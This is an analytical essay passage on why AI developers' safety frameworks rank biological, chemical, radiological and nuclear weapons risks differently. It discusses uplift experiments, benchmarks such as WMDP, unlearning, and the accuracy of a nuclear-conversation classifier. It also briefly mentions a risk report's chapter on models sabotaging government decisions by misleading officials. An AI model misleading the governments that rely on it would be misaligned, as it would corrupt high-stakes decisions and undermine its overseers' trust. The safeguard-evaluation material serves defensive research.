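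Bajema and Zarka imply a rough order among the weapons, but they don't give scores that would allow a precise ranking. They expect AI to change nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, because it can't produce fissile material or replace hands-on experience. They treat biological and chemical weapons as similar enough to discuss together. The main difference is the stage at which AI helps most, which is early research in biology, but finding ingredients and planning production in chemistry. The experts also thought laboratory automation was further along in biology, but they expected practical skill to remain a serious barrier for both.

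This supports Anthropic's decision to put chemical and biological weapons ahead of nuclear ones. It gives much less support to putting biology ahead of chemistry, and Bajema and Zarka themselves warn against that emphasis. They argue that writing about AI and biology exaggerates the threat by ignoring whether anyone wants to use biological weapons, and draws attention away from chemical and nuclear dangers.

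Their main nuclear example is a different kind of danger, though. Several nuclear-armed states are trying out AI in early warning and targeting, which could make a crisis worse or lead to a mistaken launch. That danger doesn't require anyone new to get a bomb, so it is consistent with a low ranking for AI's help in building one. A safety framework that covers only whether a chatbot can teach bomb-making would leave it out.

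The survey's evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Different people judged each weapon, and specialists may be unusually aware of the obstacles in their own fields. Bajema and Zarka mostly report the answers with phrases like "most agreed" and give no percentages. The answers also reflect AI models from 2025 and earlier. These models tended to invent facts, which was one of the experts' main reasons for doubting that beginners would benefit. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly.

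### Google's tests of all four weapons

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a third comparison. Experts worked through each stage of attack scenarios for all four weapon types and tried to get information from the model that would improve on a summary of what was already on the web. They found minimal uplift for every type. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time, and its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need.

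The nuclear answers were generally accurate and detailed enough to act on, but they contained little that wasn't already public, as one would expect if the basic science has been in print for decades. They were the best answers for any weapon type but showed no more uplift than the others, so here too the quality of an answer is a poor guide to uplift.

Google also brought in outside testers. Those who tested chemical and biological scenarios thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but it gave people with less training little help and sometimes made things worse for them. That fits the Vienna survey's description of AI as an accelerator. Other testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate" on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google gives no rating on that scale for chemistry and biology, so readers can't use the outside tests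 to rank the four weapon types.

So far, the finding of radiological uplift comes from one experiment, Amazon's, on one model. Google's tests don't confirm it, but they don't refute it either, because they used a different model and had experts do the prompting instead of students.

### Uplift and the worst case

If the claim that AI adds the most in biology means that AI helps people more with biological weapons than with others, the Amazon experiment is evidence against it, at least for beginners and noncontagious agents. The survey found no clear difference between biology and chemistry, and Google found minimal uplift in every area it tested.

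It could also mean that AI's help with biology adds the most expected harm, even if the help is small. Suppose AI raises the chance that a radiological attack succeeds by ten percentage points, and a successful attack harms 100 people. That adds an average of ten victims per attempt. If a successful biological attack would cause a pandemic that kills 10 million people, AI would add the same average by raising the chance of success by one in a million.

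So radiological weapons can rank first in uplift while biological weapons rank first in expected harm. The Amazon experiment, with about 45 people in each group, was far too small to detect a change of one in a million. Reliably detecting even a rise from 1 to 2 percent in the share of successful plans would take about 2,300 people in each group.

If an uplift from AI too small to measure is enough to rank biological weapons first, then no uplift study could count against that ranking, and its supporters can't cite uplift studies as evidence for it either. They have to argue from the potential size of a pandemic and from a guess that AI's contribution is more than zero. The same reasoning would also apply to nuclear weapons, unless scarce materials keep AI's contribution there close to zero.

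Google's capability threshold combines uplift and severity. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with few or moderate resources uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is a better criterion than either alone, but it requires estimates of harm that Google calls highly uncertain because there is so little data.

### The radiological result and the argument about materials

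Anthropic set radiological weapons aside together with nuclear ones because of the materials they need. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, writing that people with modest resources can get the equipment and supplies to engineer biological threats, but not radiological or nuclear ones. The Amazon experiment found more uplift in radiology than in biology, the opposite of what we would expect if access to materials alone determined uplift.

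The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because participants in the experiment didn't have to obtain anything. They could describe how to get radioactive material without finding out whether it would work. If the experts judged that step too generously, the experiment would understate how hard it is to get the material and make better technical advice seem more useful than it is.

The experts judged whether each plan as a whole would succeed, including getting the material. They gave the AI-assisted radiological plans a 23 percent chance of releasing the material as intended, against 11 percent for chemical plans and 7 percent for biological ones. They evidently didn't think the difficulty of getting material made a radiological attack hopeless, which is plausible given how many hospitals and industrial sites keep radioactive sources. According to Krishna and colleagues, the model improved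 the scientific and technical side of the plans. If advice can improve a plan that much, a lack of knowledge was one of the things limiting it.

The reason the uplift was largest for the radiological task is unknown. That task had one fewer stage than the chemical and biological ones, so good advice may have covered more of what a beginner needed. Participants may also have had more trouble finding and understanding the relevant science with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues make finding the cause their highest priority for further work.

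The nuclear result fits the argument about materials better, since the model gave no confirmed uplift and the technical experts put the chance of acquiring and moving the material at 8 percent. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material, and authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. But a smuggling plan contains little science for a model to help with, so the uplift would probably have been low even if fissile material were easy to get. The result therefore can't show that scarcity is the reason.

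## Reasons that are not about danger: secrecy, testing and the division of work

A company might give nuclear and chemical weapons little space even if it thought AI increased the danger of all four kinds of weapon equally. It may have no lawful way to run the tests it wants, or it may cover these weapons in another document.

### Tests that a company can't write alone

To find out whether a model helps with a dangerous task, a company needs good questions and someone who can mark the answers. For biology, it can hire academic virologists. Most of the people who could mark an answer about nuclear weapons have worked for governments, and the law limits what they may tell the company. Using only public sources doesn't fully solve the problem. The three physicists in the Livermore experiment used only unclassified material, yet censors withheld the passages that would show how well their bomb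 would have worked. The answer key for a good set of nuclear weapons questions would contain the same sort of information.

Both companies that shortened their lists have acknowledged this. OpenAI mentions "the complexity of classified information handling", and Anthropic has written that nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because the information is sensitive.

Secrecy may restrict what a company can publish more than what it can find out. Since April 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment probing Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic's account describes the resulting safeguard but not how much the models knew. A taxonomy's nuclear entry can therefore be short even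 after a lot of testing, and outsiders can't tell whether the results were reassuring.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out radiological weapons. Amazon and Nemesys measured radiological uplift with students and outside graders, and published the result. Google's testers also covered nuclear weapons, and could at least compare the model's answers with public information. A tester without classified knowledge might not recognize a correct answer that is secret, so the test may be incomplete, but that hardly justifies skipping it.

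### The nuclear classifier

After the year of probing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It announced the classifier in August 2025.

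Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. They used invented prompts instead, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right.

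Together, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts concerned weapons, so a test of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier could get all 80 right and still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent. A rate that high would matter a great deal in practice, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Even at 1 percent, a classifier that screened 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones would flag about 1,000 of the harmless ones along with nine or ten of the dangerous ones.

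The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid.

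When it was announced, the classifier was an experiment that covered only part of Claude's traffic. It can spot a request for help with a bomb without measuring uplift, or how much the model's answer would have helped, so governments and companies can build protections in a field where they can't publish a danger estimate. Anthropic offered to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But it took about 16 months to get from the start of the partnership to the announcement, and a company without such a partner would find it hard to do the same.

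### Which tests were already available

A company that wants a quick check of a model's dangerous knowledge can download the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described a first version with 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*.

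| Field | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0 | 0 |

Biology has three times as many questions as chemistry, but these counts are a poor guide to how well the benchmark tests either field. Users normally get a separate score for each, and with 408 questions, chance alone would rarely move the chemistry score by more than five percentage points. The choice of topics matters more. Li and colleagues concentrated the biology questions on agents that spread from person to person and included only some material on agents such as anthrax.

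Nuclear weapons are missing from the benchmark, despite its name. Li and colleagues cite a White House policy that covers all four kinds of weapon as well as cyberattacks, but they present threat models only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and don't explain the omission. Secrecy is a plausible reason, though this is a guess. They removed sensitive questions and had lawyers check the rest against US export controls, and a useful set of nuclear questions might not have passed.

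Li and colleagues developed a method of "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and applied it to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure that the added safety would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. The method cut one model's biology score from 76 percent to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the model's chemistry score fell only from 54 to 50. Chemistry got less protection here because dangerous chemistry is harder to separate from useful chemistry, a reason unrelated to how many people a chemical weapon could kill.

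It is harder to show that the supply of tests draws companies toward biology. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. Ready-made sets of questions accounted for about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP and two entirely biological ones, SecureBio's virology test and LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse.

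LAB-Bench is the best evidence that the availability of tests matters. FutureHouse designed it to find out whether AI could be a useful research assistant in biology, and companies adopted it as a weapons test even though it doesn't target dangerous skills. SecureBio's position is also suggestive, because it supplies biological tests and has advised Anthropic on which threats to put first. Biology is also easy to dramatize, because a speaker can bring materials to a meeting, which nobody could do with plutonium. In 2023 the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a dozen test tubes to a briefing next door to the White House and told officials that the tubes held the ingredients of a pandemic and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

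However, people may have founded biosecurity groups and written biology tests because they already believed biology was the greatest danger. Anthropic has paid for new biological tests as well as using old ones. Ho and Berg didn't compare biological testing with chemical or nuclear testing, so their review can't show whether the belief came before the groups and tests.

A shortage of tests is a poor explanation for why chemical weapons get less space. WMDP's chemistry questions have been free since 2024, and Amazon used them. Anthropic's February 2026 table on known chemical and biological weapons lists five evaluations, none of them chemical. Anthropic could easily have added a crude chemistry score, so it must have had some other reason not to, most likely its view that chemical attacks would do less harm.

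Even biology gets patchy coverage. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025. They also warn that a high score on these tests is ambiguous, although a low one is good evidence that a model adds little risk. If a company can't interpret its results in the field with the most tests, it has a weak excuse for not starting on a second field.

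### Nuclear danger under other headings

Counting only the pages about misuse makes nuclear weapons look more neglected than they are. Researchers who write about AI and nuclear weapons often have in mind the governments that already own them, as Bajema and Zarka did with their example of a mistaken launch. That example would be out of place in a chapter about people who ask a chatbot how to build a bomb.

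Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a similar division. Its chapter on sabotage covers models that mislead the governments using them, under the heading "Decision sabotage within major governments". The report never connects this with nuclear weapons. But if a model gave officials distorted advice during a nuclear crisis, the danger would belong in that chapter, and a reader who searched only the chapters on weapons would miss it. The danger is relevant to Anthropic's business because the company supplies a version of Claude to US officials on Secret and Top Secret networks.

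This partly explains why the taxonomies give nuclear weapons less space, but even a long chapter on launch decisions wouldn't show whether a model could help a government hide an enrichment plant. It also doesn't explain the limited space given to chemical weapons, which have no comparable literature on military AI.

### Longer lists in legal documents

OpenAI's two frameworks show how legal requirements can lengthen a list of risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four weapons because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both list them together. The older *Preparedness Framework* is voluntary, so OpenAI can choose its own priorities there.

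| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own priorities | Compliance with the law and the EU code |
| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical tracked, nuclear and radiological under research | All four, as CBRN |
| Severity threshold | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
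| Weapons named in the capability thresholds | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical |

The longer list in the last row changes little in practice. OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers, and the two higher ones mention only biological and chemical threats. It says it builds safeguards "principally" against those threats. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it promises to keep developing threat models and to consult national security officials. So a model that gave excellent advice on a dirty bomb would fall under the legal document's heading without reaching any specific tier.

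That is hard to justify at the lower severity threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack with 60 deaths would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far short of the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold. A dirty bomb might kill nobody and still count if it contaminated enough of a city to cause that much damage. Low severity is the best reason for giving radiological weapons little space, and it mostly no longer applies at the lower threshold. OpenAI lowered the threshold to suit the law but kept capability tiers that it had designed for much larger disasters.

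Anthropic separates the two jobs more explicitly. Its February *Risk Report* covers only its highest priorities, and the company says it will respond in separate documents where the law requires more or defines catastrophe differently. Its usage policy also prohibits help with all four types of weapon. If the report omits a weapon, we can infer that Anthropic doesn't consider it a top priority, but not that the company permits help with it or has no legal duty to assess it.

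### Whether a pandemic virus can stand in for other weapons

Companies that test biology first are relying on the results to learn something about other weapons. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, argue that this doesn't work because making sarin, explosives or a biological agent that doesn't spread involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus. They want separate tests for each. They also think companies have fixated on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglected states and organized groups.

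Biology could be a good indicator even if the steps differ, just as a student's marks in physics predict her marks in chemistry fairly well although the syllabuses have little in common. That depends on whether models that improve at biology also improve at the other subjects, and Hersman and Nelson offer no measurements of this. The Amazon experiment supports their view better than their own argument does, because a biology test would probably have missed the radiological uplift.

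Their objection is stronger for safeguards. Even if a model's score on one test predicts its score on another, a filter trained to recognize questions about viruses won't necessarily recognize questions about nerve agents. Anthropic, for example, had to build its nuclear classifier from a separate list of nuclear warning signs. A company could reasonably use a biology test to decide when to protect a model, but it would still have to check its chemical filters with chemical questions.

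Hersman and Nelson also argue that smaller threats can give warning of larger ones. Someone who explores a chemical attack with an AI model today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later, and a system that reacts only to signs of a pandemic would miss this. They cite no cases, but some evidence supports the idea. Aum Shinrikyo worked on both kinds of weapon, and by Binder's count 51 of about 132 events involving a biological agent also involved a chemical one. Many of those biological agents were probably toxins such as ricin, so the overlap may be smaller for people interested in contagious diseases.

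Their remedy is a partnership in which people with security clearances combine the government's intelligence with the companies' technical data and records of suspicious users. They suspect that a lack of classified information is part of the reason companies have retreated from some earlier commitments. The NNSA project is a version of the proposed partnership limited to one weapon and one company.

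### The case for putting the worst outcome first

Anthropic says it focuses on a few risks because its attention is limited. In an appendix to the February report, it says this focus should produce sturdier safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that some of those safeguards will carry over to other dangers. It gives priority to threats with high expected damage and a clear role for AI. It also favours threats that come with little warning, because a company has to prevent those harms in advance. A pandemic agent fits all three criteria well.

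One of Anthropic's criteria is less favourable to biology. The company gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological attacks have been rarer and less deadly than chemical ones, so biology comes first under this criterion only because of the exception. Anthropic's reason is that AI could supply missing knowledge and skill, but that could also be true of chemistry.

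Some outside critics accept the ranking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticized much of OpenAI's 2025 revision but accepted the demotion of nuclear and radiological weapons because he considers biology "by far the biggest of the four threats". He gave no figures to support this. He also rejected OpenAI's general rule that it will track only dangers it can specify and measure, although OpenAI probably demoted nuclear weapons because of that rule. His position is consistent if he thinks the demotion was right but the reason for it was wrong.

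The argument from limited attention is convincing for expensive work, such as trials with hundreds of participants, because a company that can afford only one trial should probably run it on the weapon that could kill millions. The argument is much less convincing for cheap work. Li and colleagues spent a little over $200,000 on WMDP, or about $50 a question, so the 412 chemistry questions would have cost roughly $20,000 if they were no harder to write than the others. Anthropic offers more than twice that for a single new way to bypass its biological filters.
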